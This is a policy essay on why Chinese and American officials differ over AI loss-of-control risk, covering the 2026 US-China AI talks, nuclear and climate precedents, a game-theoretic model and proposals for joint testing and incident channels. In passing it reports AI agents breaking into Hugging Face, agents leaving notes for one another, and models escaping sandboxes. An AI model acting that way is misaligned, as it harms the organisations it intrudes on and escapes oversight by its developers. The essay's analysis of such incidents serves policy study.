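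The difference between American and Chinese developers mostly accounts for the usual view that America is more alarmed about AI than China. In mid-September the American president publicly dismissed warnings that Chinese regulators had included in a safety framework. The two governments were closer on speed, since neither wanted to slow down.

The European Union's AI Act already requires developers of models that pose systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk, regardless of how soon they think a disaster might come. Britain's most useful statements are AISI's reports on what models have done in tests. In November 2023 Britain hosted the summit that produced the Bletchley Declaration, in which the United States and China both agreed that many AI risks are international and best addressed through cooperation.

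In his commentary, Zhong Yan presents China as avoiding two mistakes. He argues that European regulation is too strict for innovation, and that the American preference for leaving AI to the market gives safety too little attention. He cites the Hugging Face break-in as proof of the second point.

### A capability lag and a distant take-off

Chan attributes the difference mainly to how the two countries think about recursive self-improvement. American developers are concentrating on it and believe that a take-off, after which humans might no longer control the process, could be near. Chinese developers are working on it too, but believe the take-off is a long way off because they have limited computing power and are progressing more slowly. Chan thinks Chinese policymakers share this view, and so give more attention to supply chains and to spreading AI through the economy.

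Chinese researchers do describe such constraints. At a Beijing conference in January 2026, Tencent's Yao Shunyu named chip production, especially lithography, and the software around it as the main bottlenecks. He also said that Chinese researchers still prefer "safer problems" that others have shown to be solvable (ChinaTalk, *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*). Economic strategists describe a similar preference more approvingly. In *China's AI Strategy*, Di contrasts an American pursuit of the "singularity", when machines surpass human abilities, with a practical Chinese effort to build specialised systems that bring returns.

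The gap in computing power might explain why Americans expect a take-off soon and Chinese developers expect it much later. A lag of a few months is too short to explain the difference by itself. Estimates of the American advantage in computing power range from 3.5 to about 16 times. If self-improvement needs the computing power that American labs have today, and Chinese computing power doubles every year, Chinese labs would reach that level in about 1.8 years on the lowest estimate and four years on the highest. Someone who thinks take-off depends on computing power could therefore reasonably consider the danger distant, even though Chinese models score almost as well as American ones.

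This explanation accounts for developers' attitudes better than official warnings. The CAC described self-replication and power-seeking in 2024, before DeepSeek's R1 convinced Chinese leaders that their companies had caught up. Developers' expectations may also be changing. jacquesthibs reports that Z.ai wants its next model to be "fully self-training". His impression is that Chinese AI companies now take human-level AI seriously, but not superintelligence. That would explain why they can pursue self-improvement without sharing the American fear of it.

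### Commercial interest

Xu had a commercial reason to recommend speed, since Huawei sells the chips that faster development would need. American developers also have reasons to want their rivals to slow down. In his essay calling for pacing, Amodei wrote that a Chinese lead would "pose grave danger" and that the United States should keep its chip controls.

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* makes a related criticism of the American belief in an AI race with China. The belief emerged in 2017, when China announced its aim to lead the world in AI by 2030. The defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS responded with a sponsored article in *The Atlantic* that called this a defining moment in history. An interviewee quoted by Transformer wants people to consider whose agendas the rivalry serves.

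Commercial interests probably affect which risks companies emphasise, but they can do so in different ways. The chip controls that Anthropic supports also keep Nvidia's best chips out of China, which helps Huawei. Pacing would limit Anthropic's own growth as well as its competitors'. Safety warnings can also be profitable. Zhang Bo, a veteran computer scientist at Tsinghua University, has long stressed the dangers of unreliable AI and is chief scientist of RealAI, which sells protection for AI systems.

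Commercial interest also explains little about how regulators and the Party press describe the risk, since they don't sell chips or shares. They do have institutional interests. For example, a state security minister who describes a foreign threat also makes his ministry seem important. But it is hard to see what company or agency gains from a *Qiushi* article about AI threatening human survival.

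### Political framing

Chinese newspapers and the foreign ministry responded within two days to the proposal Amodei published on Saturday 12 September. On Sunday the *Global Times*, a nationalist state newspaper, called it a "Cold War playbook" aimed at China. On Monday *China Daily* described Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk's support for the plan as a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance. It compared the plan to a club that had written its membership rules before announcing the guest list. The same day a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, criticised "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition".

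Yet the *Global Times* had taken the danger seriously a few days earlier. *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings* (Cowhig, 2026) translates the newspaper's report of 10 September on three Anthropic researchers who feared that out-of-control AI could destroy humanity within the decade. The report relayed their "chilling concerns" without suggesting that they were part of an American plot. In its later attack, the newspaper still assumed that loss of control was possible, since it claimed that excluding China would make it more likely.

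The reaction was therefore mainly to Amodei's proposal that Chinese companies fall further behind while American ones take more time. *China Daily* fairly pointed out that a global safety framework without China would not be global. But the charge that the proposal was a ploy has no bearing on whether agents are becoming harder to control, because someone can give an honest warning and still propose a self-serving policy.

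Trump's reply on the same Monday was similar. Chinese state media said the calls for caution would benefit America, and Trump said that opposition to AI pleased only China. Both governments avoided the question of danger by discussing who would gain from a slowdown.

Official reactions are also a poor guide to opinion in China as a whole. The Carnegie Endowment's summary of *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, by Sheehan and Sophie Zhuang, describes scepticism rather than rejection in Chinese technology and policy circles, and compares it to the American response.

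### Different priorities

Tse told Reuters that Chinese and American experts "largely agree on AI risks" but frame and prioritise them differently. He has worked with experts in both countries for years, but his comment did not cover officials, who may rank the risks differently from the scientists who advise them.

Prominent Chinese scientists are aware of the danger. Zeng Yi, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, told the World Peace Forum there in July that the risk of AI replacing humans and causing their extinction had always existed, according to Guancha, a Chinese news site. In January, *People's Daily* had published a dialogue with him on why the world was paying attention to superintelligence.

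Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* describes the views of three more scientists. Huang Tiejun of the Beijing Academy of AI signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, but later argued that it was better to build stronger shields than to blunt the spear. Zhou Bowen, who directs Shanghai AI Laboratory, wants safety and capability to advance at the same rate. Zhang Bo said in 2022 that people had "already lost control" of neural networks while machine intelligence was still rudimentary.

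Chinese scientists generally avoid contradicting Party guidelines, so their public statements may not show everything they think. But they have considerable freedom when leaders have not settled on a position. Most of the statements Logogram cites were in Chinese and for Chinese audiences, so they were probably not meant to reassure foreigners. Zhang's remark is also a direct answer to the idea that only very capable systems can be out of control.

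The ranking looks different among people who shape regulation. In *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, Sheehan says he asked roughly a dozen Chinese AI policy specialists to rank a list of risks over the coming decade. In early 2024 they put job losses sixth out of seven. In early 2026 they put job losses second, almost tied with misinformation and far ahead of everything else, including catastrophic risks. Sheehan calls the exercise very unscientific, but the results match what he sees in policy documents and state media.

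China's binding AI rules reflect the same order of priorities, dealing mainly with political content, the labelling of AI-generated material and chatbots' effects on users. Chan says officials worry about fake videos of leaders, forbidden answers about Taiwan or Tiananmen Square, and unrest that could threaten the Party.

Chinese officials may also rank loss of control lower because they have more faith in the state's ability to stop it. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) suggests that Beijing could respond to a rogue AI by shutting it down, cutting off the internet and detaining those responsible. These measures might work against a system running in a Chinese data centre, but they would not reach a copy of an open Chinese model running in another country.

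### How Chinese policy changes with confidence

If a lag makes Chinese officials less cautious, their policy should have become stricter whenever they thought China was catching up. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, find roughly this pattern. Leaders loosen controls to encourage growth when they think China is technologically weak, and tighten them when they think it is strong. The economy matters too, because a government can more easily discipline companies when growth is healthy.

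| Period | How leaders saw China's position | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | Catching up, with a growing economy | Heavy investment and little regulation |
| 2020 to late 2022 | Level or ahead in areas such as facial recognition | A crackdown on technology companies, and rules for algorithms and deepfakes |
| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Behind after ChatGPT, with a weak economy | Softer rules and help for developers |
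| From early 2025 | Confident after DeepSeek's R1, but still with a weak economy | Some tighter controls alongside a campaign to spread AI |

The rules for generative AI illustrate the third period. In April 2023 the CAC published a draft that would have required developers to ensure that all their training data and output were true and accurate, which was practically impossible. Scholars and companies objected, and the final version in July was much milder. Chinese companies still had to delay their chatbots for months until the rules were ready, so officials can hold back a product even when they feel their country is behind.

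The pattern somewhat supports Xu's suggestion that China might take risks more seriously once it catches up. It also creates a problem for American policy, because chip controls that keep China behind may encourage its government to regulate less. But in the past, when the Chinese government became more confident, it mostly tightened its control of information and powerful companies. Another such crackdown would not necessarily make AI agents safer.

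### What each explanation predicts

The four explanations imply different things about what will happen as the lag narrows.

| Explanation | What should happen as the lag narrows | Fit with autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lag and a distant take-off | Chinese officials sound more like American developers | Partial: the warnings grew stronger, but the lag did not clearly narrow |
| Commercial interest | Trailing companies call less for speed, and leading ones press harder for rivals to slow | Good for Xu and Amodei, poor for the regulator and *Qiushi* |
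| Political framing | Little change; the tone depends on relations and on whether China has a say | Good for September's reactions |
| Different priorities | Loss of control receives more attention but does not displace jobs, political stability and growth | Good: stronger warnings, with no call to slow down |

Epoch AI's estimates show no clear narrowing of the lag in 2026, so a shrinking gap probably does not explain the stronger wording of September and November. Rising capability in both countries could explain it, since Chinese models improve even when the lag stays the same. But the officials who spoke most directly about models escaping their sandboxes cited American incidents. Xu's argument for speeding up overlooks the fact that these officials learned about the danger from another country's models.

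Political framing best fits the timing of the September statements. It may also have influenced *Qiushi*, whose warning appeared three days before Xi met Trump in Shenzhen, when a statement of shared concern would have been useful. But US-China relations do not explain why regulators were writing about self-replication in 2024, or why they have kept working on domestic rules for agents.

Priorities explain more of the record than the other three explanations do. Chinese officials can see loss of control as a real risk and plan for it, yet still care more about growth, employment and the Party's hold on power. This explanation's flexibility is both an advantage and a weakness, because almost any official text can be read as evidence of a ranking of priorities. It would be more clearly wrong if Beijing delayed an important Chinese model because of what the model might do on its own, and not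 because of political content.

The rules for agents are already a partial exception to Singer and Sheehan's pattern. Chinese officials evidently felt they were behind after Mythos appeared in April, so the pattern would predict looser rules. Instead, three government bodies issued the agent policy in May, and the mandatory standard followed. Officials may have decided that safer agents would help businesses adopt AI, in which case the rules are meant to promote growth as much as to limit risk. The final standard should make their priorities clearer, especially if it requires developers to withhold any agent they cannot reliably stop.

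## Do differing assessments hinder agreement between states?

In the autumn of 2026, the United States and China began official talks about the dangers of AI without agreeing how serious or near those dangers were. By December they had promised to warn each other of incidents and, according to the United States, to keep people involved in military decisions, but neither promise requires anyone to slow AI development.

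### The talks of autumn 2026

The US-China AI talks began as one item on a trade agenda. Guancha's *美财长* (2026), citing Axios, reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent planned to spend several hours in New York with Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng discussing AI, trade, rare earths and other economic issues. They met on Sunday 20 September. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that China's Commerce Ministry afterwards called this the two countries' first AI dialogue and said it took place within their trade consultations.

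Bessent then told CNBC that the two sides would set up a formal dialogue and an emergency line. He also wanted protocols that would give them a common view of the main risks, including runaway agents and non-state hackers, the Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞 reported in *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* (2026). So at least one American official regarded a shared assessment as a goal of the talks, not a condition for holding them.

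Presidents Trump and Xi confirmed the plan during Xi's visit to Washington later that week. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) records an agreement to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI, hold another round of talks in November, and open a channel for AI-related incidents. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The White House also said both leaders had agreed to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence". But the Chinese foreign ministry's statement called the talks the "China-US AI Dialogue", according to *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, an AFP report in The Straits Times.

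At the same summit, Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that he said America led by at least a year, perhaps a year and a half, and that a leader doesn't "open it up". Published estimates of that lead range from three to eight months.

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the US and China to share good practice on testing advanced models before release (ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the next day Trump announced that they had agreed on some "joint guardrails". He told a Fox News reporter that both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but that he would oppose rules that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value". Frudd's Epoch Times story *Bessent* (2026) reports both of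 Trump's statements.

China's record of the meeting is more general. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and make sure it always stays under human control.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | Super Intelligence Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
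| Incidents | A channel for alerting each other | A channel for alerting each other |
| Shenzhen, safety in general | "Joint guardrails" and moderate regulation | Communication and coordination to keep AI under human control |
| Shenzhen, military use | Humans always involved in military decisions | No specific limits on military systems |

VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks includes the military understanding. Bessent described it on television. The White House had not yet issued its own record of the meeting when CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* appeared after the summit.

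The Taiwanese newspaper UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the two sides had confirmed a second round of the dialogue for 27 November. It is unclear whether that round took place.

### How different levels of alarm get in the way

A state that thinks the danger is distant has little reason to slow down now, because it would give up growth and perhaps influence for what seems a small benefit. It also has reason to suspect the leader's warnings, since a leader gains if its followers slow down, whether or not the warnings are true. *China Daily* called Amodei's pacing proposal a "self-serving bid for profit", according to Trivium China, a consultancy that follows Chinese policy.

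Kendra Schaefer, who heads Trivium's technology research, thinks Beijing takes AI risk seriously but won't accept that its own progress is the problem. If she is right, more evidence of the danger might not remove this obstacle, because Beijing already believes the risk is real. Washington takes a similar position. Bessent called Chinese models "dangerous" on 20 November and argued that the best defence was for American labs to keep their lead, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Two months earlier, China's state security minister had described American models as a threat. If each government thinks the dangerous models belong to the other, each will see a need for stronger defences but no reason to restrain its own developers.

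Different levels of alarm can weaken even a modest promise like the incident channel. Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund, told AFP that the important questions are how the text defines an "incident" and who staffs each end. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

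The definition matters because the most useful warnings look minor. When OpenAI's agents began leaving notes for one another in May, they had not yet harmed anyone. Two governments acting in good faith could treat such behaviour differently. An alarmed government might want to hear about it, while one that thinks loss of control is decades away might consider it a software fault and report nothing.

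Still, the two governments' differences over the risk cannot have prevented an agreement on pacing in 2026, because neither wanted to slow down.

### What states can agree on anyway

States can agree to avoid a mistaken war without agreeing about superintelligence. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Christopher LaRoche imagined AI agents getting into sensitive Chinese or American infrastructure. He saw no clear way for the government responsible to assure the other that this was not a deliberate attack. Both governments would want to prevent that misunderstanding, whatever they expected of AI in ten years.

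Human control of weapons is a similar case. According to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version of this principle covers military operations more widely. China and the Netherlands have also jointly called for international rules on military AI, according to a South China Morning Post report relayed by the news site Elbalad. At the time, they were still discussing export controls, which affect ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-manufacturing equipment.

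There may be room for a further agreement on hacking tools. Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs* reports that Beijing has proposed export controls on Chinese AI tools that are trained with sensitive data and capable of hacking. OpenAI already restricts Astra's advanced cyber abilities to a small group. If both governments want to keep the most dangerous hacking models from spreading, they could discuss a common threshold. China would give up more under such a rule, though. Trivium says that about 70% of the derivative models on Hugging Face now build on Chinese ones, and publishing weights has become part of China's geopolitical position.

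Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead makes it easier for him to approve talks. But Chan considers a grand bargain or an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

The narrow agreements have been easy to reach partly because they require so little. Nobody has said whether the military understanding requires a commander to approve each strike or only the whole operation once. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. A rule about weapons also does nothing to stop an AI agent from escaping a company's test environment.

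Trade disputes have so far strained the relationship more visibly than disagreement over whether AI is dangerous. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. *China Daily* had already complained, in the editorial *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026), that Washington promoted AI cooperation while restricting high-technology exports to China. Including the AI talks in the trade talks could help, because the same officials can exchange concessions on both subjects, but a dispute over chips could then end the discussion of safety.

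### Nuclear arms control with unequal arsenals

The history of nuclear weapons supports both sides of the argument. In 1946 the United States, then the only country with the bomb, proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan. Under the plan, the United States would have kept its weapons until the controls were in place. The Soviet Union saw this as a scheme to preserve an American monopoly, rejected the plan, and tested its own bomb in 1949. Amodei's critics in Beijing made much the same complaint 80 years later.

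Yet unequal rivals did reach agreements later. In 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline and banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, although the United States had several times as many nuclear weapons. The first limits on strategic missiles, in 1972, allowed the Soviet Union about 1,600 launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles and the United States only 1,054. The United States accepted this partly because it had more warheads and long-range bombers. The two governments could find terms that both preferred to an unlimited race without being equal or fearing the same weapons equally.

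China condemned the 1963 test ban as a fraud that protected the monopoly of states that already had nuclear weapons. It tested its own first weapon the following year. A state close to catching up has more reason to refuse a freeze than one that has already caught up, and China is months behind in AI.

The incident channel also has a precedent. In 1971 the Americans and Soviets promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised event that might cause a nuclear explosion, and neither had to admit that its weapons were unsafe.

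The parallel with AI fails in several ways. The American and Soviet governments had both seen what a nuclear weapon does, so they argued about each other's intentions and never about whether the danger existed. Each mainly feared the other's weapons, whereas a state worried about loss of control has to fear its own AI systems. Satellites could count missile silos, but they cannot measure what a model will do, and someone can copy its weights in secret. Both governments also controlled their arsenals and could promise to limit them, but private companies build the frontier models, and the American government has chosen not to restrain those companies.

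### How China came to take climate change seriously

Chan proposes climate change as the better guide. In *How China became climate-pilled* (2026), he notes that in 1988 China helped found the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research, but resisted binding commitments for years. China's leaders cared more about energy for a growing economy. In parts of the country in the 1980s and 1990s, peak demand for electricity often exceeded supply by 10 to 20%. Some commentators spoke of a "low-carbon conspiracy" by the West to hold back China's development.

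Chan dates the change to the mid-2000s and gives much of the credit to a national assessment that twelve Chinese government agencies spent four years on. Published in 2006, it found that climate change already threatened China's ecosystems and food supply. After the government made clean technology a core part of its five-year plan in 2011, the conspiracy theories stopped, possibly because of censorship. Chan concludes that Chinese policymakers need to see AI safety as a domestic priority rather than a foreign demand. He thinks they could do this without believing that superintelligence is near.

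His own chronology shows how slowly this can work. In 2007, after the assessment appeared, President Hu Jintao was still arguing that developed countries should cut emissions first and that economic growth should come first for developing ones. Xi and President Obama announced climate targets together only seven years later. Accepting the evidence did not settle who should bear the burden of cutting emissions. A Chinese government that accepted the full American case about AI might similarly reply that American companies created the danger and should slow down first.

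Acting on climate change also gave China a large industry in batteries, solar panels and electric cars. Slowing frontier AI offers no comparable reward, although safer agents might sell better. Climate damage is visible in droughts and harvests, whereas the worst AI disaster would come with little warning and might happen only once. Most importantly, China's own climate assessment came about 18 years after the IPCC was founded. If the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, it would double about ten times, a thousandfold increase, during a four-year study alone.

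### When one state doubts the danger

A simple game shows how much doubt about the danger matters. Two states each choose to slow down or to race. A state that races alone gains 3 points of advantage, and the other loses 3. If there is a disaster, each state loses 20 points. If the danger is real, the chance of disaster is 25% when one state races and 30% when both do. If both slow down, or the danger is not real, there is no disaster.

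One state is certain that the danger is real. The other may be just as certain, or may think there is only a one-in-five chance that it is real. A doubtful state that races alone expects 3 − (20 × 0.25 × 0.2) = 2 points.

| Alarmed state | Other state | Alarmed state expects | Other expects, if alarmed | Other expects, if doubtful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slows | Slows | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Slows | Races | −8 | −2 | 2 |
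| Races | Slows | −2 | −8 | −4 |
| Races | Races | −6 | −6 | −1.2 |

When both states are alarmed, each prefers to slow down if the other does (0 is better than −2) and to race if the other races (−6 is better than −8). Shared alarm therefore makes a slowdown possible but does not guarantee one. With these payoffs, each state slows down only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do so.

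A doubtful state does better by racing, whether or not the alarmed state slows down. The alarmed state can foresee this, so it races too. But this leaves even the doubtful state with a payoff of −1.2, compared with 0 if both had slowed down. The doubtful state would therefore gain from an agreement that each state could enforce against the other, though its doubts rule out a slowdown that relies on trust.

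This hopeful result does not hold if slowing down does enough economic damage. If it lowers each state's growth by 2 points, an enforceable agreement is worth −2 to both. The alarmed state still prefers the agreement to racing, which it values at −6, but the doubtful state values racing at −1.2 and so prefers to race. The alarmed state could offer a concession that is worth more than 0.8 points to the doubtful state, perhaps on tariffs. A concession on chips would be more awkward, because it would shrink the American lead.

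The numbers are invented, and either country could be the alarmed state or the doubtful one. If both are doubtful, both race. In 2026, the American government acted more like the doubtful state than the alarmed one.

### What evidence would change a doubtful state's mind

The doubtful state can cooperate while remaining less alarmed than its rival. To accept the costly but enforceable agreement, it must put the chance that the danger is real above one-third. To slow down without enforcement, it must put that chance above 60%, in the version where slowing costs nothing.

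A warning from the leader will probably not achieve either. Suppose the leader would issue a warning 90% of the time if the danger were real, and 60% of the time if it were not, because warnings also serve its interests. By Bayes' rule, the warning should raise the doubtful state's estimate from 20% to only 27% (0.18 ÷ 0.66). Now suppose the doubtful state's own scientists run an experiment that would show dangerous behaviour 80% of the time if the danger were real and 10% of the time if it were not. A positive result should raise the estimate from 20% to 67% (0.16 ÷ 0.24), which passes both levels.

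The best evidence is evidence that the doubtful state can produce itself. China could, for example, recreate the conditions of the Hugging Face break-in with Chinese AI agents. Actions that require the leader to give something up are also more persuasive than warnings. OpenAI gave up revenue when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which a company only trying to frighten its competitors would be less likely to do. A skeptic in Beijing could still answer that the model wasn't ready. A serious accident with a Chinese model would probably persuade more people than any of this, but by then it might be too late to prevent the harm.

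### Joint testing by national institutes

Britain's AISI and America's CAISI have already tested a Chinese model together. They could test Kimi K3 without Beijing's help because Moonshot publishes the model's weights. Chinese institutes cannot do the same with OpenAI's Astra. OpenAI let AISI test Astra before release with the hacking filters off, but it seems very unlikely to give a Chinese government body that access.

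If it did, China would learn whether the behaviour in OpenAI's system cards is real and what causes it. But it would also see how skilled testers get the most out of a model, and those methods could improve Chinese models. The testers might collect outputs for distillation. They might also find unknown flaws in widely used software. Chinese rules in force since 2021 require companies to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within two days, and American officials would worry about who might exploit those flaws before they were fixed.

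Each side also has reason to distrust the other's tests. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which administers the restrictions on chip exports to China. When CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek in 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used it to argue that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. A Chinese developer could easily suspect that the department's testers want to find its models both unsafe and inferior. Americans would wonder whether a Chinese institute had tried hard enough to find results that would embarrass a national champion, or was free to publish them.

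Nuclear testing again offers some guidance. In the early 1960s the Americans wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet soil to check a complete test ban, and the Soviets, who feared spying, offered at most three. They settled for a ban on only the tests each could detect from outside. In 1988 their scientists measured explosions at each other's test sites with their own equipment, and two years later both countries ratified a 1974 treaty limiting underground tests.

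To avoid revealing any company's secrets, the two countries could begin by having their institutes run the same tests on Kimi K3 or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, whose weights are public, and compare the results. Since both institutes would have the same model, they could trace any disagreement to their methods, provided they did enough runs to make chance an unlikely cause. A model that oversteps in 5% of runs could easily do so twice in one institute's 100 runs and eight times in the other's, and each institute might then accuse the other of cheating.

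A shared test on open models would not cover the leader's unreleased systems, the ones that most alarm American developers, but it would give both sides a method to apply at home. Gilad Abiri (2026), in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, proposes that the dialogue turn next to what developers must do before releasing a system. If both governments required the same tests, each could judge its own developers by results the other understood. But a rule that applied only at release would miss models that companies use only internally.

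### The International AI Safety Report and China's safety association

The International AI Safety Report is the nearest equivalent in AI to the IPCC's assessments. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, led the first full edition, published in January 2025. Thirty countries, including the United States and China, nominated advisers. The report summarises published research and does not involve testing by rival governments, so a state that leads in AI has little to fear from it.

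For the same reason, a trailing state learns little from the report that its scientists could not have read elsewhere. The state does gain the judgement of a broad group of experts on which findings to believe, which may be very useful to an official who suspects every American company of exaggerating. But the report cannot assess what companies withhold, such as the evidence Anthropic removed from METR's study. It also takes many months to prepare, and the leading models can change greatly in that time.

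If Chan is right about climate change, an international report on AI will persuade the Chinese government less than a Chinese one would. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) might seem the natural body to coordinate a national assessment, and it could give foreign institutes a single organisation to talk to.

But joining the association does not let anyone force DeepSeek or Moonshot to hand over test results. An American institute that shared a sensitive test method with its members would also have to assume that Chinese developers might use it, since safety researchers in China often work beside the people who build the models. The Chinese members might fear that foreigners would use an honest report on Chinese models to argue for more restrictions. A national assessment by government agencies with access to companies would avoid some of these problems, if it took months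 rather than four years.

### Exchanging incident data

A trailing state could learn more from incident reports than from test scores. Reports can describe the conditions that led to an incident, as OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face break-in did, so that other developers can look for the same conditions in their own training. But the leader would fear revealing how capable its unreleased models are, which of its defences failed and which flaws remain unfixed. Companies would also fear punishment. Bessent has said that OpenAI's management, not "a group of agents", was responsible for the break-in.

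China might be even more reluctant. Schaefer suspects that a major security incident would lead Beijing to stop releasing open weights and keep quiet about what had happened, as it did with COVID-19. The incident channel would then fail in the most serious cases.

Distrust is hard to avoid when a government blames a runaway agent for an attack, because a state that had attacked on purpose would give the same explanation. The government could make its explanation more believable by quickly sharing the agent's instructions and activity records and helping to shut it down. A short alert could give only the time, the systems affected, whether the activity was continuing and how to block it, without revealing how the model works.

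A government can warn another state about an incident only if it knows about it. OpenAI took nine days to recognise its agents' work at Hugging Face. If the agents had entered a Chinese power company instead, Washington could not have warned Beijing in that time. Chinese investigators might well have found the name of OpenAI's server first, as Hugging Face did, and had to decide what it meant before anyone in Washington could tell them. An incident channel therefore needs domestic rules that make developers monitor their agents and report to their own governments within hours. It must also let the victim ask questions, as well as receive alerts.
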